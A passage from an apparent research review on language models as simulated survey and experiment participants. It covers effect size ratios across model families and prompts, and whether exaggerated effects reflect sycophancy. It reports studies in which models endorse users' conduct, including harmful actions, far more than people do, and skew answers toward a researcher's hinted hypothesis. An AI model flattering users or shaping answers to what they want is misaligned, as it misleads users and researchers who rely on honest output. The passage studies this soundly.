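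The choice of model seems less important here. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the eleven models in the study that found flattened gaps and one of the four in the study that found inflated ones. Llama 3.2 3B made both errors in one experiment on political headlines, where it overreacted to the label and ignored political sides.

A more likely influence is how strongly a model's training text links a group with an answer. It is widely known that richer people own more stocks, and the models reproduced that difference almost exactly from the label alone. Fewer people have written about how Catholics and atheists differ over retirement income. If this explanation is right, models should exaggerate differences where the stereotype is stronger than the real difference, and attenuate real differences that have no well-known stereotype. Ratto's findings are broadly consistent with this. On specific questions,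 the models erased differences in access to services and other lived experience, but sharpened some differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. *Plausible but Not Valid* similarly found that models reacted to every demographic detail in the prompt, including some that have no such effect in people.

Nobody has yet tested the idea directly. One way would be to ask people to guess the size of various group differences, then check whether the models' gaps follow the guesses more closely than they follow the real gaps. Wang and colleagues propose a related test that measures how much of the human variation on each question the profile explains, then checks whether the models' errors vary with that amount.

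Developers' efforts to prevent prejudice could also shrink some differences between groups. In Wang and colleagues' results, models reproduced differences by religion and ethnic origin worst, and income differences fairly well. But if models simply avoided distinguishing between ethnic groups, they should show no difference between them. Instead, in six of the eleven models, simulated respondents of Mexican origin cared less than those of English origin about American ancestry as part of being truly American, whereas real respondents of Mexican origin cared more. Ratto's finding that models exaggerated some racial differences is also hard to explain this way.

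How answers are collected may also matter. Wang and colleagues suggest that drawing one answer per respondent, as Pew did, can turn a common attitude into near-unanimity, but random draws alone should not do this. If a model gives a 70% probability of "yes" for one group and 45% for another, random draws over many respondents will give about 70% and 45%. The 25-point gap grows to 100 points only if the model always gives the more likely answer, as it does at a temperature close to 0.

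Chen and colleagues' results suggest that restoring variety is not enough to correct the gaps between groups. They used temperature 1 and also tried asking for the probability of each answer instead of a single answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the World Values Survey, asking for probabilities reduced the mismatch with the overall distribution of human answers from 0.274 to 0.037, on a scale where 0 is perfect. But group membership still explained too much of the variation in answers. In the median comparison, the excess fell only from 10.7 to 10.3 percentage points.

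Larger models seem to respond more strongly to group labels, which would reduce attenuation but worsen exaggeration. In five model families that Wang and colleagues ran at two sizes, the larger version reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the real differences in the inequality survey. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the importance of demographics more than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did.

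Chen and colleagues have published their code and data, so anyone could fairly easily recalculate their gaps using only the differences that are clear among people and keeping the sign. If Claude Sonnet 4.6's median ratio fell below 1, most of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues would come from the choice of comparisons. If it stayed above 2, the disagreement would have to come from the questions, the prompts or the models.

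## Differences between model families

In Mühlenbernd's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro exaggerated the effect of precise numbers most, Claude Sonnet 4 exaggerated it less, and GPT-4o mini mostly did not exaggerate it. Studies that give several models the same task do not support extending this ranking to whole families, so researchers cannot assume that a Gemini model will exaggerate effects or that a GPT model will not. A few individual models keep the same rank across tasks, but their families do not, and one model can exaggerate some effects and attenuate others within a single study.

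### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of families needs models of similar size and release date. Otherwise, a difference between GPT and Gemini may only be due to the models' size or age. Developers rarely publish the size of their commercial models, so researchers usually have to match them by price or by position in the developer's range.

Either all the models should reason before answering or none should. They should all get the same prompt, preferably in several wordings, because one wording may happen to suit one model. Researchers should also use several tasks, and run each query several times so that they don't mistake random variation for a difference between models.

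The comparison also needs at least two models from each family. With only one, a difference between families cannot be distinguished from a difference between individual models. Family matters only if models from different families differ more than models from the same family do. Cui and colleagues' large replication used one model from each of three developers, so it cannot test this. Pew and Ratto both found that results depended on the choice of model, but this does not show that they depended on the family.

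### Trust in managers, borrowers and babysitters

*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) comes closest to meeting these conditions, although it did not include Claude. Lerman and Dover described a person to three OpenAI models, several Gemini models and about 1,000 people. The person was a senior manager, a friend who wanted a business loan, a friend who was starting a charity, a trip guide or a babysitter. Each description presented the person as high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity. The models and participants made a decision, such as how much to lend, and then rated the three traits from 1 to 5. Each model went through every scenario 1,728 times.

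The supplement gives the average ratings for the high and low descriptions, which are enough to calculate Effect Size Ratios (ESRs). The table shows each model's ESR, which is its average effect across the three traits divided by the average human effect.

| Scenario | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini Flash (version) | Gemini Pro (version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.6 (2.5) | 2.6 (2.5) |
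| Loan | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 (2) | 1.9 (1.5) |
| Charity | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.4 (2) | 1.9 (1.5) |
| Trip guide | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 (2) | 2.1 (1.5) |
| Babysitter | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 (2) | 2.5 (2.5) |

Of the 75 individual ratios (five models, five scenarios and three traits), 74 were above 1, which indicates exaggeration. The exception was a ratio of 0.95 for Gemini 2 Flash's rating of the charity founder's competence.

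Model family made little difference. Across the five scenarios, the ratios averaged 1.97 for the GPT models and 2.06 for the Gemini models. The gap between GPT-4o mini, which averaged 1.70, and GPT-5, which averaged 2.13, was more than four times as large as the gap between the families. The manager scenario probably understates Gemini's tendency to exaggerate, because the scale left no room for a larger difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave competent managers an average of 5.00 and incompetent ones 1.03.

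Whether a model reasons before answering may matter more than its family. GPT-5, o3-mini and the two Gemini 2.5 models do, while GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro do not. In four of the five scenarios, every reasoning model exaggerated more than every other model. The exception was the trip guide scenario, where Gemini 1.5 Pro exaggerated very slightly more than o3-mini. The pattern also fits Mühlenbernd's results, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned and exaggerated most. But the reasoning models are also mostly newer, so the cause could be some other change in training. The pattern also depends on the supplement's Gemini version labels being correct, since the main text labels some of the same results as Gemini 2.5.

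The models' decisions did not follow their ratings closely, so a model that exaggerates how competent someone seems does not necessarily exaggerate what it would trust that person to do. For each extra point of rated competence, with the other ratings held constant, people agreed to spend 2.8 more days on a trip with the guide. Gemini 1.5 Pro added 0.9 days and Gemini 2 Flash added 14.5, so two models from the same family differed from people in opposite directions. With the babysitter, people added 1.9 hours per point and every model added less, from 0.3 to 1.2 hours. The total effect of a better description on the hours was probably closer to the human effect than these figures suggest, because the description raised the models' competence ratings more than it raised people's.

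### An average over 14 models

Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, tested many more models but compared only the models' average with people's ratings. They wrote profiles of likeable, mixed and unlikeable characters, and asked 14 models and 198 people to rate from 1 to 7 how much they would want to socialise with each. People rated the likeable characters 2.97 points above the unlikeable ones. The models' average gap was 3.95 points, an ESR of 1.33. When the researchers swapped the characters' genders, the ESR was 1.44.

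Most of the 14 models must have exaggerated the gap between the likeable and unlikeable characters. In the gender-swapped version, the models' average gap was 1.2 points larger than people's. The standard deviation across models was only 0.41 points for the likeable characters and 0.55 for the unlikeable ones, so a model that matched people would be unusual.

The models still differed considerably in how far apart they placed the characters. In an earlier part of the study, 34 models rated 12 longer profiles. They put the profiles in nearly the same order, but the standard deviation of a model's ratings across the profiles ranged from 1.10 to 2.41. Repeated runs gave almost identical ratings for most models, so chance cannot explain a difference that large. Anyone could calculate a separate ESR for each of the 14 models from the ratings that Mahmud and colleagues have published.

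### Both errors in the same models

The descriptions in these two studies made a person's qualities obvious, which may be why exaggeration was so common. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) used subtler material. Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch that includes words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English, such as "doekoe" for money. Eighty-three Dutch people used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how strongly they associated Straattaal and Standard Dutch with various kinds of speaker. The effect is the difference between the two ratings. Seven models did the same task with little or no reasoning, using eight versions of the instructions and five runs of each.

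The first row of the table gives the human effects in points, and the other rows give ESRs. "Reversed" means the model's effect had the opposite sign to the human effect. The Randstad is the urban west of the Netherlands.

| | Migration background | Lower class | Young | Male | From the Randstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (points) | 45.3 | 36.4 | 42.0 | 25.3 | 29.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.11 | 1.26 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
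| GPT-5.1 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.98 | 1.43 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.91 | 1.19 | reversed | reversed | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 12B | reversed | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 1.43 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 30B | reversed | reversed | reversed | reversed | 0.74 |

The attribute predicts the error much better than the model family does. Six of the seven models exaggerated the association with lower social class, and none exaggerated the association with youth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which come from different developers, had similar ratios for every attribute except gender and location. The two sizes of Gemma, Google's open-weight line, differed in direction for three of the five attributes.

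The table combines prompts that told the model to answer as a Straattaal speaker, prompts that told it to answer as a non-speaker, and prompts that specified neither. This makes the ratios less reliable, especially for a sixth question, omitted from the table, about how positively the model rated each variety. On that question, human speakers and non-speakers differed by 21 points, while the models' simulated speakers and non-speakers differed by an average of 68 points. Telling a model which group to represent therefore produced a separate threefold exaggeration.

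### Condemnation and blame

Some studies compare models' ratings rather than the size of an effect. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with experiments first run on people. In one, a man and a woman have both performed surgery, and "Person X" says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. Participants rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this statement was, from 1 to 7. In the main study, the median human ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. In a pilot that left out the probability questions asked before the ratings, GPT-4o was closer to people, averaging 1.81 against their 2.28, while Claude was again at the bottom of the scale.

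These are level errors, because everyone rated the same kind of statement. Two other pilots compared conditions. In one, the models had money to share with Person X. Claude gave 15 cents to a Person X who said the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors, and nothing to one who said the man was more likely. GPT-4o gave 15 and 14 cents. People also gave less to the Person X who favoured the man, but the paper does not report the amounts, so it is unclear which model was closer to them. In the other pilot, Person X made the same kind of remark about butchers, firefighters and construction workers. People were less critical than they had been about doctors, but both models condemned Person X about as strongly as before. So Claude reacted as strongly as it could to Person X's opinion when sharing money, but its condemnation hardly changed with the profession.

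Vitali and Banaji predicted that Claude would be harsher, because Anthropic trains it on an explicit list of principles, while OpenAI's method relies on people's ratings of answers. The prediction was correct, but the two models differ in many other ways. A general tendency to exaggerate also would not explain why Claude ignored the profession.

*Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) tested three GPT models on a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. A contestant's force is their strength multiplied by their effort, the percentage of that strength they use. Someone with a strength of 5 who uses 60% of it therefore exerts the same force as someone with a strength of 10 who uses 30%. People gave more credit to the weaker contestant, who had tried harder. All three models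 gave the two about equal credit, which is extreme attenuation of the effect of effort. When two contestants tried equally hard, the models gave more credit to the stronger one, but people did not.

The paper reports correlations and plots but no effect sizes. When the team succeeded, three models from the same family all agreed well with people on credit, with correlations of 0.90 for GPT-4, 0.79 for GPT-4o and 0.89 for GPT-4o mini. When the team failed, their agreement with people's blame ratings ranged from moderate to none, with correlations of 0.46 for GPT-4, 0.20 for GPT-4o and −0.11 for GPT-4o mini.

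### Which models keep their place

The next table summarises the results for the three best-known families. "Near-human" means within 20% of the human effect.

| Study | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mühlenbernd, main effects | 4o mini: near-human or attenuated | Sonnet 4: exaggerated | 2.5 Pro: exaggerated most |
| Lerman and Dover, trait ratings | 4o mini: exaggerated least; o3-mini and GPT-5: exaggerated | not tested | all versions: exaggerated |
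| Oldenhof and colleagues, five attributes | GPT-5.1: one exaggerated, one near-human, three attenuated; GPT-5 mini: one, two and two | Sonnet 4.5: one exaggerated, two near-human, two attenuated | not tested |
| Vitali and Banaji, ratings of Person X | 4o: level only, harsher than people | 3.7 Sonnet: level only, harshest | not tested |
| Xiang and colleagues, blame and credit | 4o mini, 4o and GPT-4: correlations only | not tested | not tested |

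GPT-4o mini exaggerated least with precise numbers and in all five trust scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro exaggerated most with precise numbers and in both of the trust scenarios for which Lerman and Dover used it. These rankings did not extend to other models in the same families, since GPT-5 exaggerated more than Gemini 1.5 Pro in all three scenarios that included both. It is unclear how Claude ranks, because each study used a different Claude model.

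The size of a model's error can vary between tasks even when its position is stable. GPT-4o mini's effects were near human size or smaller with precise numbers and 30% to 90% larger than human effects in the trust scenarios, but in Schröder and colleagues' reworded moral scenarios its typical effect was only a tenth of the human one. No single correction factor would work for this model, let alone for its family.

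### The prompt's share of the difference

Apparent differences between families can also come from the prompt. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. The prompt used either a paragraph or a bulleted list to tell the model that it was a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff. Switching from the paragraph to the list lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation by 76 percentage points. Cooperation changed by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

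The study had no human players, so this does not show that DeepSeek is the most human-like of the four. But researchers could easily draw opposite conclusions about GPT-5.2 depending on the format. The team's later paper, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), reports that GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with the prose and 23% with the list. If people cooperated half the time, GPT-5.2 would look far too trusting with the prose and far too selfish with the list.

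How the models rank by sensitivity to the prompt also depends on which part of the prompt changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive of the four to the persona's format but the least sensitive to how the prompt described the game, with a shift of only 3 points. A ranking by prompt sensitivity would therefore be as unreliable as a ranking by exaggeration.

Shifts this large are less likely in a rating task. When GPT-5.2 played against fixed strategies instead of a copy of itself, changing the format shifted its cooperation by only 27 points on average. Two copies can amplify a small difference because one betrayal provokes another, whereas a model that rates Jamie once has no other player to react to.

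On political questions, both the model and the prompt affect the answers. *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* put three questions from the 2024 American National Election Study to six models, using 600 combinations of settings. On gun control, the framing of the question explained 16% of the variation in answers, and the choice of model explained 6.5%. On the other two questions, the choice of model explained the most variation. On the questions that worked properly, the gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans were 1.7 to 2.2 times the real ones, so the exaggeration was not limited to one prompt.

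### Stable errors

In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, each of the three models kept the direction of its bias when the researchers presented the respondents' profiles differently. A result that holds across prompts can therefore still be wrong, because a model with a stable bias will repeat the same mistake.

Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr measured repeatability and accuracy separately in a study summarised on their research centre's blog (*Consistently Wrong*, CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). They ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with real people and with respondents simulated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. When they asked a model to produce a whole batch of respondents from one prompt, the respondents passed 59% of the checks for consistency between waves. When they first created a varied set of personas and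 then expanded it, the figure rose to 86%, close to the 87% for real people. But average agreement with real people stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the simulated conditions.

A researcher who reran only the simulation would have concluded that the second method had solved the problem.

### What closed training hides

Researchers could not tell why two commercial models differ even from a perfectly fair comparison, because much of the models' training is secret and developers usually change several parts of it at once between versions. Causes are easier to identify in open-weight models, because researchers can often compare the same model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. If the model exaggerated effects only after that training, the training would be the likely cause.

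Tests of 2026 models do not yet show whether the newest families differ. Park and colleagues found inflated effects with Claude Opus 5.5, and Chen and colleagues found inflated group differences with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but neither study included a GPT or Gemini model from the same year. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 respondents to the World Values Survey, 30 times each, but did not test another developer's model. The studies also used different tasks, so a difference between Claude's inflation in one and GPT's errors in another could be due to the task rather than the model.

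## Is exaggeration a form of sycophancy?

Developers usually train chat assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. If a model could also infer what a researcher hoped to find, this training might lead it to produce a larger effect than people show, which would make exaggeration a kind of sycophancy. Mühlenbernd neither mentions nor tests for sycophancy, so the evidence has to come from other studies.

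### Sycophancy and its neighbours

A rating is sycophantic only if the model changes it to match what the user wants to hear. Four other tendencies can produce similar ratings.

| Tendency | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Telling users what they want to hear | The user writes "I thought Jamie sounded great", and the model's competence rating rises from 4 to 6. |
| Acquiescence | Agreeing with a statement whatever it says | The model agrees that Jamie sounds competent and, in another run, that Jamie sounds incompetent. |
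| Social desirability bias | Giving answers that make the respondent look good | A simulated participant denies thinking less of Jamie for being vague, because that would look petty. |
| Leniency | Rating the person in the story too kindly | The model rates Jamie half a point higher than people do, whichever reply Jamie gives. |
| Hypothesis guessing | Answering in line with what the researcher seems to hope for | The model guesses that the study is about vagueness and rates the vague Jamie 3 instead of 4.5. |

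Psychologists call cues that reveal a study's purpose "demand characteristics" and the resulting changes in behaviour "demand effects". In a simulated study the researcher is the user, so a model that shifts its answers towards the researcher's hypothesis is being sycophantic.

Of the five, only hypothesis guessing should regularly make differences too large. If a lenient model raises both of Jamie's ratings equally, the difference stays the same, or shrinks if the precise Jamie reaches the top of the scale. Leniency also fits Mühlenbernd's results badly. People found precise speakers more pedantic, and a lenient model should play that down, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generally exaggerated the main effects, including those on unflattering traits.

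### How often models side with the user

The best comparisons between models and people measure approval of the user's own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Claude, Gemini and Llama families. When responding to requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39% of their answers. The models' rate was 48 percentage points higher on average, and The Decoder reports a range of 38 to 55 points for individual models.

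The models also responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The rates for advice and harmful actions count only answers that clearly took a side. The typical model gave such answers to only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. A model that usually hedges can therefore have a very high endorsement rate.

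An earlier paper, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), found subtler signs of sycophancy in eight models. When asked for advice, the models offered emotional validation in 76% of their answers, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, compared with 60% for people.

Newer models still do this. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) had ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge 1,000 conflicts twice, once as told by the person the forum had cleared and once as told by the other party. A model that clears both people is sycophantic no matter who was at fault. DeepSeek cleared both in 82.3% of conflicts through its API, the interface for software developers, but in 43.0% through its consumer chat interface. ChatGPT's rate was 24 percentage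 points higher in the consumer interface.

Sycophancy of this kind shrinks effects. By the forum's verdicts, the innocent party should be cleared 100% of the time and the guilty party never, a gap of 100 points. If DeepSeek clears both parties in 82.3% of conflicts, its gap is at most 17.7 points. Readers disagree more than a single verdict can show, so the real human gap is below 100 points, but DeepSeek's is probably still much smaller.

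Jamie is also not the user. A closer parallel would be a user who writes, "I told the insurance agent it cost about $500. How competent did I sound?" Going by these studies, models would flatter the user whether the figure was approximate or precise, which would reduce the effect of precision.

### Answers that make the respondent look good

Salecha and colleagues (2024) gave language models personality questionnaires. When GPT-4 could identify the questionnaire as a personality test, its answers shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations towards the socially desirable end. The researchers then reverse-coded the items, so that agreeing with a statement meant the opposite. The shift shrank but did not disappear, so acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, can explain only part of it.

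A shift like this is a level error, but social desirability bias can also enlarge a difference if only one condition calls for a virtuous answer. Suppose people rate a sexist remark 3 for fairness and a neutral remark 5. If a model also rates the neutral remark 5 but rates the sexist one 1, because tolerating it would look bad, the difference doubles from 2 points to 4. This could explain some exaggeration in moral judgements, but it is a poor explanation for competence ratings of someone who says "about $500", because neither a high nor a low rating makes the rater look especially good.

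One way to reduce the bias is to offer only choices that look equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) describes a questionnaire that does this by pairing statements about different personality traits. The researchers chose the pairs from 100 statements to minimise the largest difference in desirability within any pair. A version for Jamie could ask whether "competent" or "likeable" fits better. This would show whether precision moves a model's choice towards "competent" more than it moves people's, but not by how many rating points.

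### The argument and its premises

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, list sycophancy among five obstacles to simulating people. They warn that a model that can tell what researchers want may steer its answers towards those results. They present this as a possibility, since none of the simulation studies they reviewed discussed sycophancy explicitly, and they do not claim that it explains the size of models' effects. An argument that it does would need three premises:

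- The model can infer which result the researcher expects.
- Its training rewards meeting the user's expectations.
- The expected result is a large effect in the hypothesised direction.

There is good evidence that models can often infer a study's purpose. The September 2026 revision of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports a test of six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers gave them the instructions from hundreds of published social simulations and asked for the purpose of each. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. In a pilot, older models, including GPT-4o, were right in 50.8% of cases, but the pilot covered far fewer papers, so its studies may have been harder to identify.

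However, those models had been told to look for a purpose, and they did best on famous set-ups such as classic economic games. Mühlenbernd's plain prompt has far fewer clues to the study's purpose. It contains one reply from Jamie and no opinion from the user, and it doesn't show that another version omits the word "about", so a model could just as easily guess that the study is about insurance.

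There is also evidence that training rewards agreement. Klem and Peters cite 2023 work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that models repeated users' mistakes and that training on human preferences can favour agreeable answers. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues found that preference datasets used in such training implicitly rewarded social sycophancy. In the 2026 experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, even though those answers left them less willing to repair a conflict.

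But these people were rewarding agreement with their own opinions or conduct. Someone who rates chatbot answers rarely has a hypothesis about two experimental conditions, so this training seldom rewards a model directly for supporting one. For sycophancy to explain exaggeration, the habit of agreeing would have to carry over from users who want approval to researchers who want a significant result.

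The premise about size is the weakest. A researcher who simulates an experiment normally wants to know what people would do, so the most pleasing answer would be an accurate one, with an Effect Size Ratio of 1. Even a researcher who hopes for a positive result is hoping for an effect in a particular direction, not of a particular size. Sycophancy therefore doesn't explain why the models' trait ratings in Lerman and Dover's scenarios showed about twice the human effect rather than 1.2 times or five times.

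Attenuation needs a separate explanation. GPT-4o mini's typical response to the reworded moral scenarios was a tenth of the human one, and the open-weight models in Wang and colleagues' study flattened most differences between social groups. The models may have failed to guess the hypothesis in those studies, but researchers would need to check separately what the models guessed. Otherwise, the sycophancy argument could fit any result.

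### When the treatment is a request

Exaggeration is more plausibly a form of sycophancy when the experimental treatment is itself a request. Anthis and colleagues cite a study of a game in which players decide how far to trust each other. GPT-4 followed simple instructions such as "you need to trust the other player", but people did not. Its compliance made the effect of the instructions larger than it was in people.

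Persuasive messages also contain requests, such as to get vaccinated or to vote. A model simulating a reader might comply with a request that a real reader would ignore, and so exaggerate the message's effect without inferring the hypothesis. This would be closer to excessive obedience than to flattery, and it could not explain a reaction to the word "about".

Anthis and colleagues suggest reducing sycophancy by asking the model to predict people's answers as an outside expert instead of playing a participant. This should help with obedience in particular, because the message is no longer addressed to the model. They give the 70 survey experiments as an example of this kind of prompt, but GPT-4 still overestimated the effects in those experiments. Either the change of role did not remove the tendency to please, or something else caused most of the exaggeration.

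### Naming the experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Bose ran classic psychology experiments on language models in two versions. One named the experiment in the instructions, and the other presented the same task as routine. Each task also had a textbook form and one with invented content, which the models were less likely to have seen in training.

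Three of the experiments illustrate the range of results. The Asch conformity experiment measures how often a participant goes along with several people who have just given the same obviously wrong answer. In the framing experiment, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. They choose the certain outcome more often when the question describes lives saved than when it describes the same outcome as deaths. The sunk-cost experiment measures how much more willing people are to continue a failing project after spending money on it.

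The table shows the results in percentage points for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The human figures are approximate and come from earlier research.

| | People | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity, textbook | 37 | 0 | 83 |
| Conformity, invented | 37 | 0 | 39 |
| Framing, textbook | 50 | 2 | 62 |
| Framing, invented | 50 | 2 | 79 |
| Sunk cost, textbook | 35 | 0 | 0 |
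| Sunk cost, invented | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Naming the experiment raised the conformity and framing effects from almost nothing to human size or larger. In the textbook conformity task, the effect rose from zero to about 2.3 times the human effect. In its explanations, the model sometimes gave the correct answer and then said it was following the group, so it had not misjudged the lines.

This shows that naming the experiment in a model's instructions can lead it to produce an exaggerated effect, but not that the model exaggerated to please the researcher. The instructions described the task as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, and a model could take the word "conformity" as a description of how to behave. Copying the published result also cannot fully explain the 83% conformity rate, because it would have produced a rate of about 37%.

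The result held for only some models and experiments. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment, unless Bose also described them as agreeable. Naming the sunk-cost experiment had no effect on gpt-oss-120B. A general tendency to supply expected results should have appeared there too, since that experiment's expected result is just as well known.

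Bose's anchoring experiment shows that the same model can both attenuate and exaggerate an effect for a reason unrelated to pleasing anyone. Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. On an index where people score about 0.49, gpt-oss-120B scored 0 for real quantities and 0.95 for invented ones. Naming the experiment made little difference. The anchor was the only information the model had about the invented quantities, so using it was reasonable.

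In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) also told models about the experiment they were in, but got a different result. They simulated purchases of 40 products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price, and surveyed about 1,000 people for comparison. When GPT-4o mini was shown one price at a time, its willingness to buy rose with the price and then fell, whereas people's only fell. Revealing the design of the experiment consistently improved the predictions of all the models tested.

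If disclosing the design always caused exaggeration, it should have made the predictions worse. But the original predictions had the wrong direction over part of the price range, so they had a lot of room to improve. The researchers also disclosed what they were varying but not what they hoped to find, though most models could infer that higher prices make people less likely to buy.

### People who know the hypothesis

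Human participants seem to change their answers very little when they learn what a researcher expects. Mummolo and Peterson, in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, replicated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and found that telling some of them the purpose did not alter the effects. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports the same for 2,254 people who shared out money, judged a moral dilemma or received an intervention on attitudes to a group. Those who were told the hypothesis understood it, but gave the same kinds of answers as everyone else. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also concludes that the likely impact of these effects is limited.

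If a model's effects grow when it is told the hypothesis, it is responding in a way that human participants mostly do not. Demand effects cannot have inflated the human results much, so they are unlikely to hide any exaggeration by the models.

### Experiments that would decide it

The most informative test would be to give a model opposite hypotheses in separate trials. The World Bank blog post *more experimenter demand effects* describes seven online experiments that used this design with 19,000 people. For example, researchers told one group that they expected higher investments and another group that they expected lower ones. No published study seems to have done the same with language models.

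For Jamie, one prompt would say that the researchers expect precise speakers to sound more competent, and another that they expect them to sound less competent. Suppose the human effect is 1.4 points and the model shows 2.8 when the prompt states no hypothesis. Two possible results are:

| | Told "more competent" | Told "less competent" | Average | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy explains the excess | 2.8 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
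| Sycophancy explains little | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

If the two statements shift the effect by equal amounts in opposite directions, the average is the unshifted effect, and half the difference is the size of the shift. In the first row, the model had apparently already guessed the usual hypothesis, so stating it changed nothing. In the second row, an explicit statement shifts the effect by only 0.2 points. An unspoken guess should shift it no further, so it would explain at most 0.2 of the 1.4 excess points.

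A stated hypothesis is also evidence, because researchers often have good reasons for what they expect. To separate what researchers expect from what they want, the prompt could say that they expect an effect but would be delighted to find none. A sycophantic model should then shrink the effect, while a model that treats the expectation as evidence should not. Comparing "I expect" with "they expect" would also help, since Klem and Peters cite earlier work in which this kind of change affected a model's sycophancy.

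Researchers could also make the contrast between conditions harder to notice. It was already fairly well hidden in Mühlenbernd's plain prompts, and Claude and Gemini still exaggerated. They exaggerated more with the worked example, as hypothesis guessing predicts, but attention to the wording alone could also explain this. For a cleaner test, researchers could mention the price among other details of the theft, then ask the model in a separate run what the study was about. If exaggeration came from guessing, it should occur mainly in the scenarios whose purpose the model could identify.

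Reversing the scale, so that 1 means "very competent" and 7 "not at all competent", would test whether a preference for high numbers or for agreement distorts the effect. If a model is following the hypothesis, the effect should be equally large in the opposite numerical direction. A change in size would probably mean that one of these preferences is distorting it. An effect of the same size would not be evidence of sycophancy, because a model that honestly overestimated the effect of precision would give the same result.

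Another check is to test models on effects known to be absent in people, since Cui and colleagues found that models often produce them. In Mühlenbernd's published ratings, people showed no significant main effect of precision on likeability and no significant interaction for pedantry, so either could be used. A large effect in a model's ratings would not be enough to show sycophancy, since the model might have learned a false belief from published research. The researcher would need to state opposite hypotheses in separate prompts and see whether the model produced the effect in whichever direction the prompt favoured.

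The result of comparing more and less sycophantic models would depend on how sycophancy is measured. Klem and Peters point out that two tests ranked the same models in opposite orders, with a Gemini model the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. Their own results suggest a better comparison, between a service's consumer interface and its API. If sycophancy enlarges effects, ChatGPT-5.3 should exaggerate the effect of "about" more in its consumer interface than through its API, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash might do the reverse. The interfaces also differ in other ways, such as their hidden instructions, so results that fit this prediction would be suggestive but not conclusive. But if the effect were the same size in both ChatGPT interfaces, even though sycophancy is 24 points higher in the consumer one, it would be hard to maintain that sycophancy causes the exaggeration.

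## Is exaggeration a form of overconfidence?

Overconfidence looks like a more natural explanation for exaggeration than sycophancy does, because a reader who marks Jamie down sharply for saying "about" seems too sure of what the word reveals. Mühlenbernd calls the models whose effects were too large "overconfident", but psychologists use the word more narrowly.

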